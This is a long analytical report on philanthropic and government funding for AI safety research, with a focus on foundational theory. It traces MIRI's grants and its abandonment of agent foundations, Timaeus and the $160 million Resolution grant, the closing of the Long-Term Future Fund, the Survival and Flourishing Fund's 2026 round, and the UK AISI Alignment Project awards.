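Most of the expected new donors hold shares in AI companies. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending across all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that the next wave of safety funding depended on two stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, reports that Anthropic had gone public by late November and asks what would happen if AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could shrink existing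 funding as well as the hoped-for new money.

### Policy work and shares in AI companies

The September figures do not cover policy work, so they cannot show whether it grew faster than research. The post announces that Caleb Watney will lead Coefficient Giving's AI policy work in Washington. Because Good Ventures is now more open to right-of-centre groups, the policy programme can fund a wider range of organisations than it could in 2024.

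A donor who owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest when funding policy work, because the resulting policies may change the company's value. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the couple's stake at about $500 million in November 2025. Tuna told the magazine that they had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle early in 2025 to direct any large return to philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

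Coefficient Giving now invests in AI and biosecurity companies itself. Manifund reports that, in an October 2026 post, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures keep no stake in these companies by default. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that their AI policy funding doesn't depend on how well the companies do. For the companies it covers, this rule goes further than the earlier arrangement, under which a rise in Anthropic's value could still increase the money available for the couple's own giving.

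### Tallinn's priorities and the 2026 round

Jaan Tallinn's priorities cover policy much more than theory. Shapira (2026), an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, summarised them for applicants in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*. Tallinn's main aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and he divides the work into restrictive and constructive efforts.

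The restrictive efforts are certification of large data centres, speed limits on training runs, liability laws, labels for AI-generated interaction, committees that could veto large deployments, and global off-switches. All are policy work or engineering that supports it. The constructive efforts include AI tools for health and collective intelligence, hardware that can shut itself down, quantitative safety guidelines that humans can read, and moral principles that might lead an AI beyond human control to treat people well. A theorist could apply under the safety guidelines and a philosopher under the moral principles, but agent foundations is not named.

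Some of Tallinn's spending follows this list closely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* include a separate 2024 round for hardware-based controls on AI. The fund has also announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting a system in which leading AI companies inspect one another under independent supervision. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds, the evaluators matter as much as Tallinn's list of priorities. The six main-track evaluators for 2025 included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI. Applicants in agent foundations therefore had at least two evaluators who knew the subject well, even though Tallinn's priorities did not mention it.

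Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, which grew far beyond the fund's expectations. Tallinn is providing $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The recommendations cover 115 grants to 114 organisations. The table compares the fund's estimates with the results Manifund recorded in mid-October.

| Track | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
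| Main | $10–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom | $2–4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness | $2–4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | $10.40M |
| Total | $14–28M | $63.13M |

The Freedom Track is for work that prevents concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track is for work that empowers people who lack power. The "Synthetic Mean Recommender" is apparently an artificial evaluator that averages the human evaluators' views.

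These totals do not show how much money went to each kind of work. The tracks differ in their evaluators' values, not in research method, and every eligible application goes to all of them. In 2025, for example, nearly all of the award to PIBBSS, a research organisation, came from the Freedom Track. The large Freedom total could therefore include theoretical research, policy work or anything else its evaluators favoured.

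Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's 2025 grant list shows $79,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, or 0.2% of the $34.33 million round. Adding the full awards to Timaeus and PIBBSS brings the total to about $1.37 million, or 4%. This is a very rough estimate of foundational funding, because it includes these organisations' applied work and training and leaves out independent researchers and theorists at other organisations. Still, it suggests that foundational research received only a small part of the money, even though the evaluators were sympathetic to it.

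Moskovitz's participation is surprising given the events of 2024. Todd had named Lightcone among the organisations that Good Ventures would no longer fund. Two years later, Moskovitz was funding a process in which some of the evaluators come from the same community, and he had tentatively offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone's platform. Perhaps the S-process solves the problem Good Ventures described, because evaluators do the work that had overstretched Good Ventures' leaders. Neither sum commits Good Ventures to a long-term relationship with any grantee.

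The Survival and Flourishing Corporation organises the fund's grant rounds. Its head, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September that the process in this round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the corporation had not forwarded some grants that evaluators recommended. It now consults nine outside organisations about disputed proposals, and asked them about 30 to 35 of the proposed grants, though it says they have no veto. One enthusiastic evaluator can still secure most of an award unless the corporation refuses to process it.

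### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, averaging about $43,000. Many went to people without an organisation behind them. In August 2025 its lead wrote in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI* that it occasionally supported macrostrategy too. By then its grantmaking had slowed sharply. Manifund counts 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, totalling $1.2 million. The average grant that year was about $58,000, so spending fell because the fund made far fewer grants.

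The managers announced the closure in August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The manager who wrote the post, speaking only for himself, said that other funders had set up large programmes for technical safety, career transitions, policy and field-building since 2017. He also doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep knowledge of a field. The fund had relied on researchers and organisers who made grants part-time, and they now had other work that seemed more valuable.

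His remaining reason was legal and administrative friction. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and some of the grants he most wanted to make created legal or reputational risks for it, including grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy advocacy. Over time he found himself ruling out grants because of the charity's constraints.

None of these reasons is a judgement against foundational research, but the difficulties affected grants to individuals, which are often the only kind an independent theorist can accept. The post does not explain why payments fell so far in 2025, a year before the closure. The fund's last narrative report covers the period to March 2024, so there is no public account of how its managers chose between theory and other work during the decline.

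The fund had about $3.7 million left. Roughly $2.8 million is going to existing applicants and other long-term projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million is going to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on the transfer to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader replied that personal ties were a bigger problem than fees, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. Theorists without such ties have reason to share this concern.

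### What the successors will fund

The new fund will mainly support technical AI safety and AI governance, but also field-building and forecasting, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. A small minority of grants can go to digital sentience and work on what a flourishing future would look like. The announcement does not mention agent foundations or other theoretical research, but "technical AI safety" is broad enough to include them. Most grants will be below $150,000, and individuals can apply at any time.

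Lowe Lundin, who runs the fund, and his colleagues think the field lacks organisations more than anything else, and they want to help people found new ones. They expect most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal, and this tolerance of failure suits theoretical research. But a mathematician who wants to spend a year on one problem, with no plan to hire anyone, would meet the fund's terms without serving its main aim of creating organisations.

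The fund had published no grants by 1 November 2026, so there is no record yet to judge it by. Its application form carried a warning about slow responses. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* treats it as a new fund that needs its own evaluation, despite its overlap with the old one.

Lightcone Commons does not define a research agenda. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a neutral platform where any nonprofit, company or individual can apply by answering four questions. Funders choose which evaluators to follow, and that choice largely determines what gets money. The fifteen evaluators confirmed by November include Soares, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on agent foundations. If funders follow them, theoretical proposals should have a much better chance there than with a funder that employs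 only specialists in current models.

The platform expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, up from an original estimate of $15–25 million. It had not published its recommendations by 1 November, but one recipient had announced its own award by then. Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events, announced $275,000, so the money is not reserved for research, let alone theory.

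Lightcone has a much smaller programme explicitly for a foundational subject. Its Corrigibility Research Fund, managed by Max Harms, supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. The fund promised at least $200,000 in grants and prizes for 2026. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each. A grant of that size can pay for a few months of someone's time, but not for a research group. The fund has also awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

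### Four funders that barely mention theory

Longview Philanthropy publishes little about what its donors support. Its Frontier AI Fund backed 18 organisations in its first nine months, up to September 2025. In a discussion under *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, its staff said that reports on its private funds go only to donors, which lets those funds support riskier or confidential projects. Those projects could include foundational research, but no public document confirms it. Longview is also closing the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), which took donations from the general public.

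The Astralis Foundation funds AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and safety and governance capacity in Europe. The grantees it names work on law, governance and field-building. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. As of August, it planned to reach $100 million in grants in 2027. Few theorists are likely to benefit from that growth unless their work bears on international agreements.

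The Future of Life Institute, an early recipient of Tuna and Moskovitz's funding for AI risk, lists its main areas of work as policy and research, futures, communications and grantmaking. It gave eight grants totalling $7.08 million in 2025, according to Manifund. The largest was $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and $1 million went to HITRECORD, a media company. The institute has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the programme, which removes a source of funding for young academics for now. Its only open programme funds people who make online content about AI safety.

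The OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In September 2026 it was advertising for a programme director in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software behaves as specified. The advertisement has since disappeared, and the foundation has not announced an appointment or a programme. It is still recruiting a programme officer for model safety.

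## Organisations whose funding rose or fell: MIRI, Timaeus and Resolution

Foundational research can end because funding runs out or because the researchers stop believing in it, and grant totals are not enough to tell which happened. An organisation's history sometimes makes the cause clear. MIRI gave up agent foundations, while Timaeus grew from a small seed grant and became part of Resolution. All three are unusually prominent, so their histories are poor evidence about how many good groups never started. A group of theorists that applied to every funder in 2023 and raised nothing would have left no announcements.

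### MIRI before its first large grant

According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities interested in existential risk and in clearer thinking.

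Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who later ran Open Philanthropy, was an early critic of the institute. He thought AI carried enormous risks but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell 2010), and he later explained why at length (Karnofsky 2012). The institute wanted a theory of how to give an extremely capable AI "Friendly" goals, meaning goals in reasonable harmony with what humans want.

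Karnofsky thought that even if the institute completed such a theory and 100 highly qualified people checked the argument, the chance that acting on it would end in catastrophe was above 90%. The proof might contain an error, the formal definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might have a flawed model of the world, and nobody could run an experiment first to check.

He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. A very capable AI could be a "tool" that reports which action scores highest, rather than an "agent" that carries out the action itself. Google Maps works this way, displaying the best route but leaving the driving to the user. He expected AI to develop in ways that would make the theory irrelevant, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

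The objection about tools has become the least convincing, since AI companies now sell agents. The last objection has held up better, because the institute had in mind systems whose goals are written down as a function to maximise. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on data, and nobody writes down their goals in that way.

Karnofsky doubted the organisation as well as the theory. It had few impressive endorsements and passed up chances to test its own abilities. In 2009 it lost $118,803, or 22% of that year's budget, to theft. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating, although he thought the case for giving it some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied on the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success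 would make the institute the best charity. He rejected that argument, and in 2012 he noted that the institute's leading figures did too.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director and now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reviewed a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He agreed with many of its complaints, especially about past competence, and thought the rest were incorrect but had not yet been clearly answered in writing. In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky defended the theory, arguing that the mathematics of a safe tool is not much easier than that of a safe agent. He also admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation, and wrote that it had lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors had kept giving enough money.

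In 2013 the institute renamed itself MIRI and made technical research its main activity. In a conversation with Karnofsky that October, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, and Muehlhauser mentioned workshops and "trying out grant writing" (Open Philanthropy, *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). MIRI had evidently chosen mathematics before it knew whether grantmakers would pay for it. By 2015 its expenses were $1.65 million, three times its 2009 budget. The theoretical programme had grown without a large institutional funder and despite Karnofsky's advice to donors.

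### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, with Karnofsky as executive director, examined MIRI's programme in 2016 and asked for notable results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent five, all on agent foundations. It favoured work by newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what an additional researcher would be likely to contribute.

Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check. For example, if a system has one second to estimate the probability that a very distant digit of pi is a 7, a sensible answer is 10%. Standard probability theory instead requires a probability of 1 if the statement is provable and 0 if its negation is. The remaining result concerned how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

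Two of four technical advisers examined each of the four papers in detail. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The funder also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The process ended with a day-long meeting.

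The reviewers considered how much progress MIRI had made, and the advisers also considered whether the work would reduce risks from AI. On progress, most found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on self-reasoning, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

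On relevance, the advisers generally did not think that solving these problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). Coefficient Giving now thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, so on its current view this objection applies in full. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought that versions of the research could have significant value.

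MIRI had predicted that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the unimpressed reviews were weak evidence about its progress. MIRI would also struggle to raise money on its results, because outsiders could not tell whether its programme was succeeding.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, which would have been enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It settled on $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget, saying this amount would best signal its attitude. Its reasons for the grant included doubt about its own assessment, the value of having unusual views in a small field, and MIRI's early work on describing the alignment problem. It also wanted to compensate senior staff for the time they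 had spent on the review.

MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far and said that, together with a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, it would help double the research team. That plan still depended on other donors. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, told the reviewers that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would no longer spend time on fundraising.

### Larger grants, same doubts

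The review did not properly cover MIRI's best result, logical induction, which was one of the five results. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Roughly, no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. MIRI had not yet written up the result and wanted to keep it confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it, although Christiano and Dewey assessed it from a presentation.

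A year later, a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding gave logical induction a very positive review. Open Philanthropy cited that review as a main reason for its next grant, which was two and a half times as large per year. Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement, because it had since made several others in AI safety. It remained sceptical about the value of the research after considering all its advisers' views, but the new review had persuaded it that there was a real chance the work would be extremely valuable.

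| Award | Sum | Term | Per year | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50M | Uncertainty about the review; MIRI's past contributions |
| October 2017 | $3.75M | 3 years | $1.25M | Positive review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2.65M | 2 years | $1.33M | Combined judgement of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7.70M | 2 years | $3.85M | Combined judgement of the same committee |

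These four general support grants total $14.6 million, and their terms overlap. The last two were not based on any new published assessment of the research. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that its committee for effective altruism support set the sum. It gave the same explanation in 2020 for a grant almost three times as large per year.

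MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget. Most of the new grant came from Good Ventures (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*, 2020). The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him and other funders covered his share. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave MIRI $300,000, half of the $600,000 MIRI had expected.

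Much of this money probably paid for work other than agent foundations, even though the grants grew after a favourable review of a theorem. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI focused mainly on a new set of engineering-heavy alignment projects and continued its theoretical programme on a smaller scale. Because the grants were general support, MIRI could make that change without asking its funder.

### Why MIRI gave up agent foundations

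MIRI was well funded when it lost confidence in its research. In December 2020, ten months after MIRI's largest Open Philanthropy grant, Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent $7.7 million that year, the most it spent in any year from 2019 to 2023 and about twice the annual budget at which Soares had said in 2016 that he would stop fundraising.

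The verdict applied to the engineering-heavy work, not to agent foundations. MIRI continued to support the Agent Foundations team on a small scale in 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand it. In 2023 it made policy its first priority and communications its second. The policy work aimed for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says MIRI changed its priorities because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

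MIRI attributed this decision to the slow pace of alignment research, both its own and the wider field's. A shortage of money probably did not drive it. MIRI (2024) reported that it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, and had aimed for reserves of that size for years. It had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019.

MIRI was soliciting donations in the same post, so it had a reason to present the change as a matter of principle. It also thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, because the case for it was simpler. But it thought the strategy might instead be harder to fund, and it did not know whether the donors who had supported its alignment research would pay for communications and policy work. An organisation with two years of reserves that mainly wanted financial security would have had little reason to take that risk.

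The strongest evidence is how MIRI parted with the Agent Foundations team in 2024. According to *MIRI updates*, MIRI's leaders considered making the team an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity handles money and legal matters for a project. Donors would have given funds restricted to the team, so the research need not have drawn on MIRI's reserves. The leaders still decided to part ways. A MIRI employee explained in the comments that the leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to want to keep supporting it, although he personally thought its existence did more good than harm.

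Good Ventures' withdrawal from the rationality community is unlikely to explain the decision either, because it came in June 2024, months after MIRI announced its new priorities. Abram Demski, a member of the team, later wrote that the decision process took up much of his research time in the first half of that year, so it almost certainly began before June. MIRI's leaders might have heard privately what Good Ventures was planning, but nothing in their statements or MIRI's accounts suggests that they needed the money.

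Some staff disagreed with the new strategy. One of them, Lisa, argued in a note she added to MIRI's announcement that research was the organisation's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more empirical work, and theoretical frameworks that drew on the agent foundations research and could support safety standards.

MIRI had moved close to the conclusion its critics reached in 2016, though for different reasons. Most of its researchers took part in a poll in autumn 2023, and their median forecast for human-level general AI was nine years away, around 2032. That date falls within the period for which Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted that agent foundations would help. The advisers doubted that the theory was relevant to deep learning, while MIRI's leaders mainly doubted that anyone had time to finish it.

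MIRI's work in 2026 looks very different. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduces AI StopWatch, which offers daily digests and a podcast on AI news, covering jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction risk.

### What became of the researchers

A lack of money did affect the researchers once they had left. Demski, who had co-written one of the papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not secured a grant. He set up a page on Patreon, a site for monthly donations. The highest tier was at first $50, and one reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to earn a salary.

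People inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue with roughly the same research. His main programme, tiling agents, is the study of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties that matter for safety. An AI system that builds a successor more intelligent than itself cannot predict the successor's behaviour in detail, so it needs general grounds for trust. Demski hoped the same results would show when humans can justifiably trust an AI system.

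He also said that MIRI had kept some of its research private, with the idea that something would happen once it found a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what. He thought this secrecy slowed research by removing outside feedback. Karnofsky had made a similar complaint in 2012. Secrecy probably hurt fundraising too, because a new funder cannot assess results that a researcher is not allowed to share.

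When the split became public, some readers thought that an independent team could raise money from donors who disliked MIRI's politics, and one of these readers was helping the researchers find fiscal sponsorship. But the team had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) later applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received only $79,000 in 2025, less than a sixth of Open Philanthropy's cautious grant of 2016. Someone at AFFINE later commented that it still looked as though the researchers would apply for funding separately.

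MIRI's leaders ended the programme because they lacked confidence in it, and its researchers then could not get the money to rebuild it elsewhere. The funding problem followed partly from MIRI's decision, since an outside funder could reasonably hesitate to support a team that MIRI, which knew its work best, had just declined to host even at other people's expense.

### Timaeus and the value of a first grant

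Timaeus began a year before that split, with much less money than MIRI. It said at its launch that it would work on singular learning theory and on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training. It had no central office and collaborated mainly through online seminars and a chat server.

Timaeus's initial funding was $143,000 in August 2023. Manifund credits it to four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch, who did not have to convince a committee. In early 2025, Timaeus received $1.56 million from Open Philanthropy, about 11 times as much.

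Timaeus combined theory with experiments, so it could show funders experimental results as well as theorems. Researchers can check an estimate of a language model's learning coefficient against what they later find in the model. Agent foundations has few comparable tests because it studies idealised agents. This difference may have helped Timaeus win funding, although no funder has published its reasons in as much detail as Open Philanthropy did for MIRI.

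Manifund argues that the first grant was extremely valuable. It compares the grant to shares in a start-up and estimates that a $143,000 stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, by the time Resolution received $160 million. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting. The estimate amounts to crediting the regrantors with just under 5% of the Resolution grant.

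This is weak evidence of impact. It values research by the money it later attracted, which reflects Coefficient Giving's expectations rather than any improvement in AI safety. Coefficient Giving may also have funded Resolution mainly for the other researchers who joined it. Manifund chose its examples in hindsight, after asking an AI model to rank its past regrants. Estimating the return on a typical early grant to a theorist would require counting the failures as well.

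The more modest claim, that $143,000 got the organisation started, is quite believable. Without it, the founders might have found another donor within a few months, or some of them might have taken other jobs. Nobody can check which would have happened, but small early grants matter most when a group has no results and its members have other options, as was true here.

### The Resolution grant

In June 2026, Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in a new nonprofit called Sequent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described it as a portfolio of "under-resourced research bets" on giving people higher confidence in the safety of superintelligent AI. Its founders included Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, who had previously worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, and Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, who had left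 a tenured post to apply singular learning theory to alignment. Two weeks after the launch, the nonprofit changed its name to Resolution. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a formal verification start-up was already called Sequent.

The grant followed in July. Resolution divides the $160 million into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on computing needs and successful hiring. The base alone is more than seven times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in the four grants from 2016 to 2020. Pirate Wires (2026) puts the full grant at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit.

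The funder confirmed the money only six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution announced it in the second week of July, so the talks must have begun by the end of May, before the public launch. In 2016, the same funder used four advisers, eight outside reviewers and about 100 hours of one officer's time to decide on a grant 1/320 the size.

Coefficient Giving's faster approvals and larger budget explain part of the difference, but the founders' backgrounds must have helped. In 2016, Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and almost no practical machine learning experience. Irving had worked at three leading AI laboratories and a government institute, and Murfet had been a tenured academic.

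Resolution's programme is partly theoretical and partly empirical. Two examples from its founders' fields show where the line runs:

| Subject | Theoretical work | Empirical work |
|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Proving how a model's geometry affects what it learns | Measuring that geometry in trained models |
| Debate between AI systems | Proving when an honest debater can win | Testing whether judges reach correct answers |

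Irving helped to establish debate as a subject, but the table is not a list of Resolution's projects or a guide to its budget. The money will pay for AI systems to help with reasoning and for processors to run small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution has ruled out large training runs. It is hiring theorists who want to move quickly and empirical researchers who want more rigour, and it plans to pay well above nonprofit and academic norms. When it announced its launch as Resolution, it set a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

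The programme relies on the argument that AI can now speed up theory. The founders also believe that theory makes it easier to tell which automated research is worth pursuing. In the first version of the launch post, under the name Sequent, they wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". The MIRI review is a reason for caution, because MIRI's papers also contained proofs and the main dispute was whether the theorems mattered for the safety of real systems. A proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the AI that companies will build. Resolution's experiments could help test those assumptions, at least for features that current models share with later ones.

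Resolution also aims to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. This suits foundational research because a negative result is a legitimate outcome. However, almost a third of the grant depends on growth in staff or computing, which is a poorer fit because a small group of theorists can make progress without either.

Much of Resolution's capacity came from existing teams. When a researcher moves there from the British institute or Timaeus, the field gains computing power and perhaps better pay, but the number of theorists stays the same. Until Resolution hires from outside the field, the number of people working on theory will therefore grow less than the funding.

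Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at first. This leaves Resolution even more exposed to one funder's change of mind than MIRI was in 2020, when it relied on Open Philanthropy for about 60% of its expected budget. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has shown success with partly automated research. Meanwhile, the theorists who left MIRI could benefit from the base grant, which includes a small budget for alignment research outside Resolution. Nothing in the announcement reserves any of that budget for agent foundations.

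### Tsimerman's institute

Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which is supposed to encourage leading mathematicians to start working on alignment. Resolution instead brings together researchers who already work on it. The grant to the institute is closer to field-building than to funding for a particular theory. It is one sixteenth of the size of Resolution's grant, but more than two thirds of what MIRI received in its four general support grants.

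MIRI tried something similar with far less money when it began running workshops for technical researchers in 2012. It worked outside academia and had to persuade them to take an unfamiliar field seriously. A Fields medallist will find that much easier, and his reputation probably also helped the grant get approved quickly. But the funder cannot tell in advance from his reputation whether the mathematicians will choose problems relevant to the safety of real AI systems, which was the main doubt about MIRI's research in 2016.

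## How theoretical proposals fare in open calls

Resolution and Tsimerman's institute got their grants through direct talks with Coefficient Giving. Theorists without such connections mostly have to rely on open calls. Of the recent calls, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project probably tried hardest to attract them.

### What the Alignment Project wanted

The institute (UK AISI) opened the call in July 2025 with £15 million and gave applicants six weeks. That was a lot for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million in Open Philanthropy grants for technical alignment and oversight in the previous year, although this category is narrower than technical safety as a whole.

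Applicants had to address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or how to design systems that do not attempt them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these problems into questions for separate disciplines, "roughly ordered from most theoretical to most empirical". An economist or a cryptographer could therefore look for a problem described in familiar terms without first learning the AI safety literature.

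The institute said in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. Many of the agenda's questions concern debate and other ways to supervise very capable AI. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that this emphasis reflects earlier work by the institute's staff and collaborators, and that applicants should not read it as a ranking of importance.

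Theory also had support among the project's advisers and backers. On the AI Security Institute's website, two of the seven advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, endorse the project because it seeks provable guarantees of alignment. According to Business Today (2026), OpenAI contributed because it wanted to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods did not last. OpenAI also said that its money would not influence which projects won funding.

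### How the institute judged proposals

For the first stage, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem, 500 for deliverables and a timetable, and 200 for the budget. Applicants could use the first 500 to explain what they wanted to solve, why it mattered, how they would solve it and what was new about their approach. Five hundred words is enough to describe a variation on a familiar experiment, but very little for explaining a theory that the reviewer has never encountered. MIRI complained in 2016 that its reviewers would not have enough time for discussion, although those reviewers had far more than 500 words to read.

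Shortlisted applicants then worked with a "research sponsor" from the institute for about four weeks to improve their proposals. A separate panel assessed the final versions, so the sponsors could not vote for projects they had helped to write. This stage probably helped academics new to AI safety, but only those who had been shortlisted.

UK AISI's *How to apply* sets out five criteria:

- The proposal must be relevant to the project's aims.
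- It must be feasible, with defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes.
- It must be innovative, going beyond small improvements to existing work.
- It must be actionable, with tangible outputs and a route to impact.
- The team must have the skills and budget to deliver it.

UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate and long-term effects. It counted research papers as deliverables, so theorists did not have to promise software. But when asked which criteria mattered most at the first stage, it replied that successful proposals would be likely to show relevance, feasibility and "practical impact", an answer that could reasonably have discouraged pure mathematicians.

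### Who won

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The UK government said the funded projects came from eight countries.

By then the budget had grown to £27 million. The backers included the British, Canadian and Australian AI institutes, public research funders (CIFAR, UKRI and ARIA), companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), and several philanthropies and investors, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. If all the money went to the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000.

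Some awards are much smaller. Four Canadian projects each receive $165,000 for one year, plus computing resources, with a possible second-year extension (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

The table classifies 11 of the 60 awards, based on short public descriptions. A project counts as theory if its only described output is a model, a framework or a guarantee, and as experiment if the main work is building or testing an AI system. Projects that combine the two, or whose descriptions don't make the method clear, are listed under "both or unclear". Discipline means the field that the project's main tools come from, which may differ from the researcher's department.

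| Project and lead researchers | Discipline | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris) | Economics | Theory |
| Designing human–AI interactions (Smolin, Dworczak) | Economics | Theory |
| Game-theoretic safety guarantees (Jin) | Game theory | Theory |
| A mathematical model of misalignment (Van Roy) | Mathematics | Theory |
| Data needed to learn honest preferences (Duchi) | Statistics | Both or unclear |
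| Corrective training after deployment (Kong) | Statistics | Both or unclear |
| Very rare failures of language models (Jiang) | Statistics | Both or unclear |
| More predictable training (Silverstein, Ganguli) | Physics | Both or unclear |
| Simulated physics data for testing theories of learning (Kahn) | Physics | Both or unclear |
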